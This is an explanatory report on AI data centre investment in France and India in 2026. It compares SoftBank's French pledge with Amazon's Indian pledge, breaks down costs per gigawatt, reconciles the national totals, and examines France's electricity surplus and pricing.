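# France and India as hosts for AI data centres in 2026: what each offered investors and what each obtained

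## What were France and India trying to attract, and why?

An AI data centre is a building, or more often a group of buildings, full of servers on which companies train and run AI models, with the power supply and cooling those servers need. France and India are among the countries competing to host such sites, and within four weeks in the early summer of 2026 each received a record pledge. On 30 May the Japanese technology investor SoftBank Group pledged up to €75 billion for data centres in France (SoftBank Group, 2026). On 25 June Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, met Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and welcomed the company's "record $48 billion investment" in a post on X, reproduced on his official website (PMIndia, 2026). Both sums are pledges, meaning publicly announced intentions that usually carry no penalty if the company changes its mind.

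### How a data centre works

The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard rack from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in AI. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly the demand of 100 American homes, whereas a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Packing the chips closely lets them exchange data quickly, but it also creates the main engineering problem, because nearly all the electricity a rack draws becomes heat.

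Because fans cannot remove so much heat from so small a space, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit, which carries it out of the server rooms. Some sites then use a cooling tower, where part of the water evaporates. Others blow outside air over refrigerating coils, which saves most of the water. Every large site also needs backup generators, typically diesel, and a substation to connect it to the grid.

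The industry measures data centres in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run. Floor area is a poor guide to that limit, and chip counts go out of date with each new generation. One gigawatt would power around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). In France, sizeable projects need 50 to 250 megawatts (MW) on average, and the largest under study can exceed 1 GW, according to *Implantation de centres de données* (2025), a guide from the economy ministry's directorate for business (DGE).

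Those gigawatts can refer either to the power for computing equipment alone ("IT power") or to the power for the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. At peak load, site power is about 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Google and Amazon, and about 1.4 times for most others. One pledge of "1 GW" could therefore supply up to 40% more computing than another, depending on which measure each uses. At the 1.4 ratio, GPUs use only about 41% of a site's power, according to Epoch AI's breakdown.

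Distance from the user matters much less than power. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Some uses, such as self-driving cars, need a short delay. For most others, a site in northern France or Hyderabad can serve customers on another continent, so a country with spare electricity can bid for work from abroad.

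### What a gigawatt costs

Most of the money goes on chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data centre database, puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and the network between them account for $26 billion of that, and the facility, land and utility works for the other $12 billion. The total is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power. Newer equipment may cost more. Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, has put a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

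Chips also lose their value sooner than buildings do. In a model of a typical American site, Epoch AI estimates yearly costs of about 24 cents for every dollar spent on servers and 13 cents for every dollar spent on the facility, including replacement and the cost of capital. On the split above, that is roughly $6.2 billion a year for the servers and $1.6 billion for the facility. The model's electricity price and rate of use imply a yearly power bill of about $0.6 billion. Foxconn's estimate is $1.3 billion, which is still much less than the cost of the servers. On Epoch AI's numbers, five weeks of idle servers cost as much as a year's electricity, so an investor has good reason to value an early grid connection above cheap power.

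The size of a pledge also depends on whether it covers the chips or only the buildings. Choose France's *Dossier de presse* (2026), the press kit for the French president's yearly summit for foreign investors, lists two projects with very different costs per gigawatt. Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out computing power, announced more than €8 billion for 240 MW, which is over €33 billion per gigawatt. Verne, a data centre operator, and the investment firm Ardian announced up to €5 billion for 500 MW, or up to €10 billion per gigawatt. The most likely explanation is that Nebius counted the servers, while Verne and Ardian left them to their future customers.

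### Who builds

A hyperscaler (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft or Google) builds data centres for its own cloud business. It owns the servers and rents them mostly to existing customers. Amazon is doing this in India, where it plans to expand its data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad.

A developer has to find tenants. Many offer colocation, renting out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. SoftBank is a developer in France. It intends to build and operate the sites and expects demand from AI companies, cloud providers, businesses and public institutions, but it named no tenant when it made the pledge. French officials are aware that developers may not find tenants, and DGE advises public landowners to look for developers that have already identified customers, ideally with signed letters of intent, and for buildings that could serve another purpose if the market weakens.

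Funds supply capital and tend to work through a company they own or join. Brookfield, a Canadian investor that bought the French operator Data4 in 2023, plans to put up to €30 billion into AI infrastructure in France. Data4 will build its new site at Escaudain. MGX, from the United Arab Emirates, is in a joint venture with Nvidia, the French AI company Mistral AI and the French state investment bank Bpifrance. Funds and developers overlap (SoftBank is itself an investment holding company), but their motives can differ. DGE warns that some investors have more purely financial motives and aim to sell the site once it exists.

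The two countries drew different mixes of investors. *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment*, an Associated Press report (Roy, 2026), lists foreign pledges to India only from hyperscalers: $15 billion from Google, $17.5 billion from Microsoft and, at that date, $35 billion from Amazon. In France, the six entries under AI infrastructure in the June summit's press kit are developers, funds and smaller cloud companies. None is Amazon, Microsoft or Google, although the organisers spoke of world-class hyperscalers setting up in the country. France therefore had more capacity on offer with no eventual users yet named.

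### Two middle powers, with reservations

Neither country can match American or Chinese spending on AI, and analysts often call such states "middle powers". Chatham House, a policy institute in London, uses the term for countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still want to influence how others develop, use and govern it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in Fortune (2026), uses it for most advanced economies other than those two. France fits that definition easily, but India fits it only loosely because of its low income per head. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urges India to look to peers such as Brazil, South Korea and France in Dataquest's *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty*. This report uses the term for a state that has real influence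 over AI but cannot decide alone how the field develops.

It fits France badly because France shares decisions with the rest of the European Union, though it offers investors access to the whole European market, which is far larger than its own. According to Brookings, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI, in late June 2026, after France had at first opposed taking part. Electricity also limits France. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW equals about 5% of power generation in the United States but around half of it in France.

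India's 1.4 billion people give it a home market that few middle powers can offer, so a cloud company has some reason to build there whatever the government does. Modi bases the country's claim to be at the forefront of AI on that population figure in narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister Welcomes Global Leaders to AI Impact Summit in Delhi* (2026).

### From Paris to New Delhi

In February 2025 Modi and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris, where investors announced €109 billion of investment in France. Macron called AI a question of sovereignty, and Chatham House quotes his later remark that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage".

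A year later, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, scheduled for 16 to 20 February 2026. The government had just proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. On the eve of the summit, Modi invited the "whole world's data to reside" in India, as NDTV's *We Invite Whole World's Data To India* (2026) reported. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, told Roy that India hoped to attract up to $200 billion for data centres over the next few years.

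The Choose France summit followed on 1 June 2026 at Versailles, with 71 announcements worth €93 billion, nearly half of it from SoftBank's first phase. Macron (2026) says in *Déclaration du Président de la République en présence de Masayoshi Son* that he and Son, SoftBank's chief executive, first discussed the pledge in early April during a state visit to Japan, and that he challenged Son to be ready by the summit. The political calendar therefore set the deadline, leaving about two months, very little time for a programme of this size.

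Modi met Jassy on 25 June. Amazon added $13 billion for AI and cloud infrastructure to the $35 billion it had announced in 2025. The $35 billion covers all of Amazon's businesses in India, not only data centres.

### What the two governments said they wanted

Both governments emphasised jobs. Shortly before the Delhi summit, Modi said data centres would be a major source of work for young people, NDTV reported, and he welcomed Amazon's pledge in similar terms. The French organisers counted more than 15,600 jobs across all the announcements at Versailles. Data centres employ few people once they are running, about 50 full-time staff per 100 MW by DGE's estimate, so most of the jobs would have to come from building the sites and from any industry that develops around them.

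That helps explain why each government tied data centres to manufacturing. France wanted factories for data centre equipment, and SoftBank's pledge came with a plan for a production cluster in Dunkirk with Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment. France also wanted new uses for derelict industrial land in the north. India's budget paired the tax holiday with increased support for electronics components and a second round of its semiconductor programme. Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), a government paper, links the package to Viksit Bharat, the official goal of a developed India by 2047. Its argument for the tax holiday is that data centres need a lot of capital upfront and take years to pay off, so investors will favour a country with predictable rules.

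France had its own motive, which was to use its surplus electricity. Macron said the country exports more than 90 terawatt-hours a year, and he spoke of turning energy that already exists into AI capacity. In its press kit, the government adds that data centres would give nuclear and renewable producers a steady outlet for their power. This is a sensible aim for a country with a surplus, and any data centre operating in France serves it, whoever the owner is.

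Macron also wanted France to be "by far" the first country in Europe for data centres and computing capacity, and wanted Europe to catch up in the field. India had wider ambitions, with Vaishnaw predicting that it would become a major provider of AI services and describing it as a trusted partner for poorer countries that want affordable AI.

Sovereignty is the stated aim that is hardest to reconcile with attracting foreign investment. Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, said that SoftBank's investment would contribute to "our goal of digital sovereignty", meaning control over the computing and data on which the country depends. DGE argues more cautiously that sites in France reduce dependence on infrastructure abroad but protect data from foreign laws only under certain conditions, such as SecNumCloud, a French security certification for cloud services. At the Delhi summit, Modi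 made national sovereignty one of five principles for AI, explaining that data belongs to its rightful owner (PMIndia, 2026). Vaishnaw described India's strategy as "self-reliant yet globally integrated", but the tax holiday rewards foreign companies for running their worldwide business from India, which promotes integration more than self-reliance. Chatham House judges that domestic data centres bring middle powers partial gains in sovereignty even when foreign firms build them. "Partial" seems right for both countries, because a government gains some control over a building on its territory, but the owner of the servers still decides what runs on them and for whom.

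## What do the SoftBank and Amazon pledges contain?

SoftBank promised France a certain amount of data centre capacity at a cost of up to €75 billion. Amazon's $48 billion pledge is a five-year budget for all its operations in India, from cloud computing to parcel delivery. Comparing the two figures requires removing spending unrelated to data centres and then working out who pays for the chips.

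### How SoftBank arrived at 5 GW

SoftBank's French pledge began with a direct request from a president. Berthelot (2026), in *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers*, reports that Masayoshi Son was used to such requests from company leaders, but one from a head of state intrigued him enough to study it seriously. At one point Son floated a figure of $100 billion.

Son gave his own account of the pledge beside Macron on 1 June (Son, 2026, *President Macron and SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son Deliver Joint Statement in Paris*). Macron asked Son how much he could do, and Son offered to try for 2 GW, then raised that to 5 GW after they exchanged text messages. By the summit, SoftBank had sites for roughly 3 GW and was evaluating another 3 GW. SoftBank set the total before it had found all the sites, which helps explain why more than a third of the capacity still had no site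 when SoftBank announced it.

According to SoftBank Group's release, a first phase of €45 billion is to deliver 3.1 GW by 2031 at three sites in Hauts-de-France, France's northernmost region: Dunkirk (in the commune of Loon-Plage), Bosquel and Bouchain. The remaining pledge of up to €30 billion and 1.9 GW is for additional sites across France, for which SoftBank gave no names or dates.

Several reports misstated this division. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, assigned the whole €75 billion to three northern data centres. Reuters' *SoftBank to build up AI data centres in France with major investment* (2026), citing Son's interview with the newspaper La Tribune Dimanche, put more than 5 GW at Bosquel and Dunkirk alone. Both are wrong according to SoftBank's own figures, which total 3.1 GW for all three northern sites.

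ActuIA's *SoftBank in France* wrongly describes the last €30 billion as conditional on the success of the first phase. SoftBank set no such condition, and the remark by Son that ActuIA quotes in support doesn't contain one. Macron was more accurate, saying that the rest could arrive in the coming years and that other sites were already in mind.

### The three sites and the partners

SoftBank plans a 1 GW campus in Bosquel, a village south of Amiens. It will develop the campus through a joint venture with Sesterce, a French AI cloud company, and will own the majority, according to the press release in StorageNewsletter's *Choose France Summit 2026* (2026). The partners also plan a €10 million fund, managed with the region, to promote AI use in local businesses, schools and community organisations.

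EDF, the state-owned electricity producer, chose SoftBank to build and run a 400 MW data centre on the site of a former thermal power station at Bouchain. SoftBank would hold the land under a construction lease, in which the tenant builds on land that the owner keeps.

Subtracting those two from 3.1 GW leaves about 1.7 GW for Dunkirk, making it the largest of the three sites. It is also the site about which SoftBank has disclosed the least. On 10 November, Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported in a single line that SoftBank had obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW project in France. That size matches none of the three sites as first described, so either one of them has changed or SoftBank has found another.

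The factories will also be in Dunkirk. SoftBank plans to use its own robotics to make enclosures for data centre equipment in one plant, and Schneider Electric is to assemble power modules in another. SoftBank gave no separate cost for the factories. The remaining named partner, SB Energy, is an energy and data centre developer that SoftBank backs. It will help develop the projects in general.

EDF had selected SoftBank only as its preferred bidder for Bouchain, so Macron overstated that site's status when he called the sites confirmed and their 3 GW certain and firm. The two companies were to sign a preliminary lease while SoftBank carried out technical, environmental and administrative studies, and they could sign the final lease only after the permits were granted.

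Macron uses "confirmed" loosely in the same speech. He said that earlier Choose France summits had brought in €87 billion of foreign investment, "confirmed, delivered". Business France's *9th Summit Press Kit* (2026, English edition) gives nearly the same figure, €88 billion, as the total that companies *announced* at the eight summits from 2018 to 2025. Almost half of that, €40.8 billion, was announced in 2025, and companies can't have carried it all out within a year.

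The sources also give different dates. SoftBank promises the first phase by 2031. Reuters reported that Bosquel would open in 2028 and Dunkirk in 2031, while Macron said the sites would be finished between late 2029 and mid-2030 and fully operational by the end of 2030. SoftBank's date is the safest to use because the company set it itself.

SoftBank doesn't intend to supply all the money either. Son said it would rely on project finance, in which lenders lend against a site's expected income. He also said its customers would be hyperscalers, but named none. Berthelot reports doubts about whether Son can finance all his plans. The €75 billion is best understood as the cost of a programme SoftBank would lead, with an unknown share coming from its own funds.

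### What Amazon's $48 billion covers

Amazon's pledge combines $35 billion for all its businesses, announced in December 2025, with $13 billion for AI and cloud, added in June 2026. At the time of the first announcement, SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had already pledged $4.4 billion in India through 2030, and that it was unclear whether the new plan would increase that sum. In June, Amazon put its total for AI and cloud at over $21 billion between 2026 and 2030.

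If $13 billion of the $21 billion given in June is new, about $8 billion of the $35 billion pledged in December was already for AI and cloud. The other $27 billion or so goes to the rest of the company. Amazon's plans for 2026 alone include more than 20 new warehouses for customer orders and over 100 local delivery stations. It is also expanding in "quick commerce", the delivery of groceries and other small orders within minutes.

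Outlook Business' *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Meets PM Modi* quotes Jassy's post on X, in which he wrote of over $48 billion, "including $21+ billion in AI and cloud infrastructure". Modi mentioned only the $48 billion in his own post. That total is more than twice the AI and cloud amount, so it overstates what Amazon pledged for data centres.

Amazon says customers will have access to Trainium, its own AI chip, at its two clusters in Mumbai and Hyderabad. It has not published the capacity of the clusters' expansion in gigawatts or said how much of the $21 billion is capital expenditure. The sum could include some running costs, because Amazon describes it as being for "expanding and supporting" infrastructure.

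Even so, the plan nearly quadruples Amazon's annual investment in India. Amazon counts over $88 billion of investment there from 2010 to 2030, which implies about $40 billion in the sixteen years to 2025, or $2.5 billion a year. The plan for 2026 to 2030 comes to $9.6 billion a year. The Next Web's *Amazon to invest an extra $13bn in Indian cloud and AI* (2026) cautions that companies tend to revise large multi-year pledges as conditions change. Amazon has advantages over a newcomer, since it already runs both clusters and has customers for them.

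### The two pledges on one basis

The table below uses a rate of $1.16 to the euro, at which Berthelot converts €75 billion to $87 billion. Both yearly figures assume five years of spending, the period Amazon gives for its pledge and Reuters gives for SoftBank's first phase.

| | SoftBank in France | Amazon in India |
|---|---|---|
| Headline sum | up to $87 billion | $48 billion |
| Data centres and cloud only | up to $87 billion | $21 billion |
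| Part with named locations and an end date | $52 billion | $21 billion |
| The same, per year | $10.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| New money in mid-2026 | up to $87 billion | $13 billion |
| Capacity | 5 GW | not stated |

SoftBank's headline pledge is 1.8 times Amazon's. Its pledged yearly spending on data centres at named locations is about 2.5 times as large. The second comparison is better but still imperfect, because one pledge excludes chips and the other almost certainly includes them.

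Son said the €75 billion was for the data centres, and that chips and systems would come on top. Amazon, by contrast, owns the servers in its cloud, and its pledge mentions the AI chips customers will use, so its $21 billion must cover a good deal of computing equipment. By Epoch AI's cost estimates, the facility, meaning buildings, land and power equipment, accounts for roughly a third of the total cost. At that share, Amazon would spend about $1.3 billion a year on facilities, an eighth of SoftBank's $10.4 billion.

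Buildings probably take more than an eighth of Amazon's money, because part of it will go on ordinary cloud servers, which draw less power and cost less than AI servers. If buildings took half, Amazon would be spending $2.1 billion a year on them and SoftBank five times as much. The real ratio probably lies between that and the ratio implied by an eighth, provided that SoftBank builds what it has promised.

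Based on the same estimates, $21 billion would pay for roughly 0.7 GW of whole-site power, at $30 billion per gigawatt including servers. Cheaper servers would allow more capacity, but even twice as much would be less than half of SoftBank's first phase.

### Cost per gigawatt, and who pays for the chips

Cost per gigawatt separated Nebius from Verne and Ardian, and it can distinguish the other pledges too, but only if all the capacities are measured the same way. Companies rarely specify which measure of power they use. SoftBank seems to count power for the whole site. The *9e édition du Sommet Dossier de presse* (2026), the French edition of the press kit, gives the initial grid capacity at Bosquel as 1,000 MW, the same as the planned size of SoftBank's campus there.

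Epoch AI's estimates, converted to euros, are about €8 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power for the facility alone and about €26 billion with servers and network. Most of the large pledges are close to one of those two figures per gigawatt.

| Project | Sum | Capacity | Per gigawatt | Servers included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data4, Escaudain | €5 billion | 0.7 GW | €7.1 billion | almost certainly not |
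| Phoenix Group, France | up to €4 billion | 0.5 GW | €8 billion | almost certainly not |
| Verne and Ardian, Paris region | up to €5 billion | 0.5 GW | €10 billion | probably not |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | $15 billion | about 1 GW | about €13 billion | in part, at most |
| SoftBank, first phase | €45 billion | 3.1 GW | €14.5 billion | no |
| SoftBank, remainder | up to €30 billion | 1.9 GW | €15.8 billion | no |
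| Nebius, Béthune | over €8 billion | 0.24 GW | over €33 billion | almost certainly |
| SoftBank, Ohio | $500 billion | 10 GW | €43 billion | almost certainly |

The Ohio project SoftBank announced in March 2026 is the most useful comparison for the French one because SoftBank is developing both. Berthelot gives Ohio's potential cost as $500 billion for 10 GW, or $50 billion per gigawatt, which is three times the French figure. Higher American building costs could not explain a gap that large. The Ohio figure is close to Foxconn's estimate of up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, so it very probably includes the chips.

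If SoftBank had quoted its French project on the same basis as its Ohio one, 5 GW would have come to about $250 billion. Macron could have announced a far larger number, but most of the extra money would have gone to chipmakers outside France. The smaller sum is more informative for a host country because a much larger share of it pays for things that workers have to build on site.

SoftBank's €14.5 billion is still well above the €7 billion to €10 billion that Data4, Phoenix, and Verne and Ardian expect to spend on buildings of the same capacity. SoftBank has given no breakdown. "Up to" may mean it has allowed generously for rising prices, or the sum may include equipment that the other developers leave to their tenants. This is the least certain point in the table, and it matters because at Data4's rate the same 3.1 GW would cost about €22 billion, half of what SoftBank has announced.

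Epoch AI's estimates suggest the servers for the first phase would cost about $64 billion, more than the $52 billion SoftBank has pledged for everything else. As of June 2026, no company had publicly promised to pay for them. The money would have to come from tenants, or from lenders willing to finance the tenants' chips.

Google's project at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, falls between the two groups. Its budget of about €13 billion per gigawatt is too large for the buildings alone, on Epoch AI's numbers, but only half of what a fully equipped site would cost. Google designs its own AI chips, which cost it less than Nvidia's would. It may also plan to install some of the servers after the five years that the pledge covers. Either way, the $15 billion can't be taken as the price of a finished gigawatt of AI computing.

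### The other large pledges

Brookfield's pledge of up to €30 billion is the largest in France after SoftBank's. Brookfield had already announced €20 billion of it in February 2025. It will divide the money between a site at Cambrai and the new one at Escaudain. Data4 says the Escaudain campus will cost €5 billion for 700 MW in four data centres, according to Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*. That is only half of Brookfield's extra €10 billion. The rest may be for servers or for a larger project at Cambrai, but Business France does not give the split.

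MGX's joint venture is building a campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, with an initial grid capacity of 700 MW, according to the press kit. At the 2026 summit the partners raised their target to as much as 3 GW across France and said they would soon choose a second site, which would cost about €7.5 billion. They gave no capacity for that site, so its cost per gigawatt is unknown. The 3 GW target covers the whole venture, and €7.5 billion could pay for only a fraction of it.

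French investors also have plans, which are not included in the pledges from a summit for foreign investors. OpCore, owned by the French telecoms group iliad and funds managed by the investment firm InfraVia, has been negotiating with EDF to build on the site of another former power station, at Montereau. It expects to invest about €4 billion for several hundred megawatts. If it used all 700 MW of the site's initial grid capacity, the investment would be €5.7 billion per gigawatt, which again would cover buildings but not AI servers.

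Foreign investment in India comes in larger and less detailed blocks. Roy describes Google's $15 billion as a five-year plan, or $3 billion a year, and Microsoft's $17.5 billion as a four-year plan for cloud and AI infrastructure, or almost $4.4 billion a year. With Amazon's $4.2 billion a year, the three hyperscalers intend to spend about $11.6 billion a year in India, slightly more than SoftBank's first phase would cost in France. That total, however, includes the cost of at least some of the servers.

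India's own conglomerates have announced larger totals over longer periods. Around the time of the Delhi summit in February 2026, Adani Group pledged about $100 billion for data centres running on renewable power by 2035, and Reliance Industries pledged about $110 billion for AI and its infrastructure over seven years. Spread evenly, these come to more than $10 billion and more than $15 billion a year. They are corporate ambitions extending up to a decade, and they warrant more caution than a five-year budget from a company that already has the customers. Adani is also Google's partner at Visakhapatnam, so adding its total to Google's may count some buildings twice.

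### Reconciling the national totals

At least three totals for France were circulating by mid-June 2026. The official €93 billion covers everything on the Choose France list, including factories, warehouses and pharmaceutical plants. It includes only the first phase of SoftBank's pledge, which was sensible because the rest had no sites.

The six data centre entries in the press kit add up to about €80 billion on that basis: €45 billion from SoftBank, an additional €10 billion from Brookfield, €8 billion from Nebius, €7.5 billion from MGX, €5 billion from Verne and Ardian, and up to €4 billion from Phoenix. Smaller AI projects, the biggest being €2 billion from the software company Salesforce, bring the total to about €83 billion, so roughly €10 billion of the €93 billion is unrelated to AI.

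Chang's total of more than €110 billion for AI and data centres follows from the same list if SoftBank is counted at its full €75 billion. The data centre entries then add up to €109.5 billion, and the smaller projects bring the total to almost €113 billion. Chang's total is therefore larger than the official one even though it covers fewer projects.

Chang also reports about 10 GW of new capacity. This is almost certainly the sum of SoftBank's 5 GW, MGX's 3 GW, Escaudain's 0.7 GW and the roughly 1.2 GW from Nebius, Phoenix and Verne, which comes to 9.9 GW. The total is not comparable with the €110 billion, because MGX's 3 GW includes Fouju, where work had begun before the summit, while the €110 billion includes MGX's second site but not Fouju.

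Montor (2026), in *Data centers*, gives an even higher total of €125 billion. The pledges add up to almost exactly that figure if one counts all of Brookfield's €30 billion, rather than just the €10 billion increase, and only the first €100 million from Phoenix. If Montor counted this way, €20 billion of the total dates from the AI summit of February 2025 and is already included in the €109 billion that investors announced there.

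According to ActuIA, €20.8 billion of the investment that French officials highlighted at Choose France in May 2025 came from commitments already made at the February summit, chiefly by Brookfield. Adding up the summit totals therefore overstates what investors have promised France. The 2026 press kit avoids this double counting for Brookfield by specifying the increase, but it does not say whether MGX's second site was already part of the Emirati plans announced in 2025.

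France's totals come from lists of projects that a reader can add up, whereas India's $200 billion was the investment Vaishnaw hoped for. Roy describes the pledges from Google, Microsoft and Amazon as part of that pipeline. Together they came to $67.5 billion, about a third of the total, but this included all $35 billion of Amazon's original pledge, which also covered warehouses and delivery stations. Counting only Amazon's cloud spending, and adding the $13 billion it pledged in June, the three companies' pledges total $53.5 billion.

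The rest of the $200 billion has to come largely from Indian groups such as Adani and Reliance, whose two programmes would together exceed the full $200 billion if both were completed. Adding up announcements therefore easily produces a total of "over $200 billion", but it is hard to assign that total to any particular period.

At the 2026 summit, foreign investors pledged about $127 billion for data centres and cloud computing in France, counting SoftBank's pledge at its maximum. The total falls to about $92 billion without SoftBank's second phase, which has no site. Foreign pledges for the same purposes in India total $53.5 billion. Most of the French money would pay for buildings that still need tenants and servers, while the Indian money comes from three companies that will use the data centres themselves and buy at least part of the equipment.

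## How much electricity can each country supply to data centres, and at what price?

SoftBank's first phase in France would use about 23 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity a year, and the full 5 GW about 37 TWh. The estimates are based on an assumed average use of 85% of capacity over the year. A half-empty site would use much less, while one that trains models around the clock could use a little more.

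| | France | India |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption | 447 TWh (2025) | about 1,700 TWh (year to March 2025) |
| Share that 3.1 GW would use | 5.2% | 1.4% |
| Share that 5 GW would use | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| Net exports | 92 TWh | close to zero |

The French totals come from *Principaux développements des marchés français de l'électricité et du gaz naturel* (2026), the annual report to the European Commission by CRE, the French energy regulator. India's total covers the public supply and excludes power that factories generate for themselves.

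Data centres on this scale would be new to France. The country's 471 sites that each use more than 1 gigawatt-hour a year consumed 4.3 TWh in total in 2024, according to *La consommation d'électricité des data centers en 2024* (2026), by SDES, the environment ministry's statistics office. SoftBank's first phase would use more than five times as much. Even so, the full 5 GW would take only 40% of the electricity France now exports.

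India has almost no net exports to redirect, so it would have to generate the extra power. It already adds more generation each year than SoftBank's plans would require. Consumption rose by about 70 TWh in the year to March 2025, nearly twice what 5 GW of data centres would use.

### Why France has power to spare

French nuclear output has recovered from a crisis while demand has stayed flat. Nuclear plants produced 373 TWh of the country's 547.5 TWh in 2025, the third yearly increase in a row. Consumption, corrected for weather and the calendar, rose by only 0.9% and was still about 6% below its 2014–2019 average. CRE attributes the weak demand to lasting efficiency gains and to people using less.

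France has surplus electricity nearly all the time. It was a net importer in only 1% of hours in 2025, and its net exports averaged 10.5 GW. SoftBank's 5 GW of data centres would draw about 4.3 GW on average. Supply is tightest in cold weather, because many French homes have electric heating, and a data centre that runs constantly adds to demand then too.

France's surplus depends heavily on the reactors of one company, EDF. In 2022 EDF shut many of them to inspect and repair corroded pipes, nuclear output fell to about 279 TWh, and France imported more electricity than it exported. EDF forecasts, in figures reproduced by CRE, that output will be 350 to 370 TWh a year in 2026 and 2027 and 345 to 375 TWh in 2028. At the low end of the range for 2026 and 2027, output would be 23 TWh below its 2025 level, a drop equal to the yearly consumption of SoftBank's first phase.

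### How a large user buys power in France

Until the end of 2025, a scheme called ARENH required EDF to sell up to 100 TWh of nuclear output a year to competing suppliers at €42 per megawatt-hour (MWh). Suppliers asked for 135 TWh for 2025, so the regulator cut their requests by about a quarter. A data centre benefited if its supplier passed on the low price.

The scheme's replacement, in force since 1 January 2026, lets EDF set its own prices. The state taxes EDF's nuclear revenue at 50% above one threshold and 90% above a second, and returns the money to all consumers through lower bills. CRE does not expect prices to trigger the tax in the near future. A new data centre therefore cannot count on a regulated price, but it would have some protection if prices rose sharply again.

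A data centre in France can buy power on the wholesale market, directly or through a supplier. Power for next-day delivery cost an average of €61.1 per MWh in 2025. The price of contracts for delivery over the following year fell from €71.9 per MWh at the start of January to €50.8 at the end of December. These contracts fix the price for only one or a few years, but a data centre lasts for decades and its lenders want to know its costs well ahead.

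EDF's long-term contracts address that problem. Under what EDF calls a nuclear production allocation contract, the customer pays part of the price in advance and receives a share of the reactor fleet's actual output, typically for ten years or more. If the reactors produce less than planned, the customer receives less power and must buy the rest elsewhere. Data4, which Brookfield owns, signed one in 2025 for 40 MW over twelve years from 2027. That is less than 6% of the 700 MW Data4 plans at Escaudain.

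EDF doesn't publish the prices in these contracts. The full cost of producing power from the existing reactors is about €60 per MWh, and EDF has little reason to sell below that for a decade or more. Buyers can get French nuclear power only from EDF, which owns every reactor and runs more than 70% of the country's generating capacity. At Bouchain, EDF would be SoftBank's landlord and is also the most likely supplier of its electricity.

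### How long the surplus could last

France's net exports in 2025 could have run about 12 GW of data centres at 85% of capacity. Projects had reserved nearly 21 GW on the grid by October 2026, up from 5 GW at the end of 2024 and 14 GW in November 2025, according to *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), a report by the regional news site Breizh-Info. If companies built all of it and ran it at 85%, it would use about 156 TWh a year, so France can supply these projects from its surplus only if many of them fail or run well below capacity.

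The Shift Project, a think tank that works on reducing carbon emissions, projects French data centres' electricity use in *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026). Its high-trend scenario assumes that developers carry out a large share of the projects that now hold grid rights. In that scenario, data centres use 80 TWh in 2035 and about 120 TWh in 2050 (Breizh-Info gives the more exact figure of 117 TWh). Using 117 TWh in a year would require nearly 16 GW of capacity running at 85%, or three-quarters of the reserved capacity.

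Electricity use by data centres in France would have to grow by about 30% a year to rise from 4.3 TWh in 2024 to 80 TWh in 2035, far faster than the 7% growth SDES recorded between 2023 and 2024. Many reservations are for sites with no announced tenant, and some developers may be holding grid rights mainly because they are valuable. The projection is more useful for showing what the grid rights would imply than as a forecast.

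The test still casts doubt on a permanent surplus. If data centres used 80 TWh in 2035 and nothing else changed, only about 16 TWh of today's exports would be left for all other new uses. The Shift Project's comparisons imply that electrified transport will need about 40 TWh in 2035, and producing hydrogen by electrolysis about 20 TWh. Railways already use part of the transport figure, but electric cars, lorries and hydrogen would still need well over 16 TWh. New wind and solar farms would have to supply the difference.

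The Shift Project concludes that the surplus could disappear by 2035 if France meets its climate goals. Until then, it considers the risk of conflict between electricity uses to be limited, but significant if renewables grow more slowly than planned. Under its high trend, France would face a shortfall by 2050 unless it builds nuclear or renewable plants very fast. The think tank's earlier report, *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs*, estimated that French data centres could use around 40 TWh in total in 2050 and remain compatible with carbon neutrality. SoftBank's 5 GW would use nearly all of that.

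Others are less worried about the next few years. *Plug Baby Plug* (2026), a set of proposals from a French working group on electrifying the digital sector, cites the December 2025 outlook of RTE, the company that runs the high-voltage grid. RTE judged that France had more generating capacity than it needed and ruled out conflicts between uses of electricity. The Shift Project also sees little risk of conflict before 2035 if renewables stay on schedule. Its disagreement with *Plug Baby Plug* is more about how much electricity to promise now to sites that will still be running in 2050.

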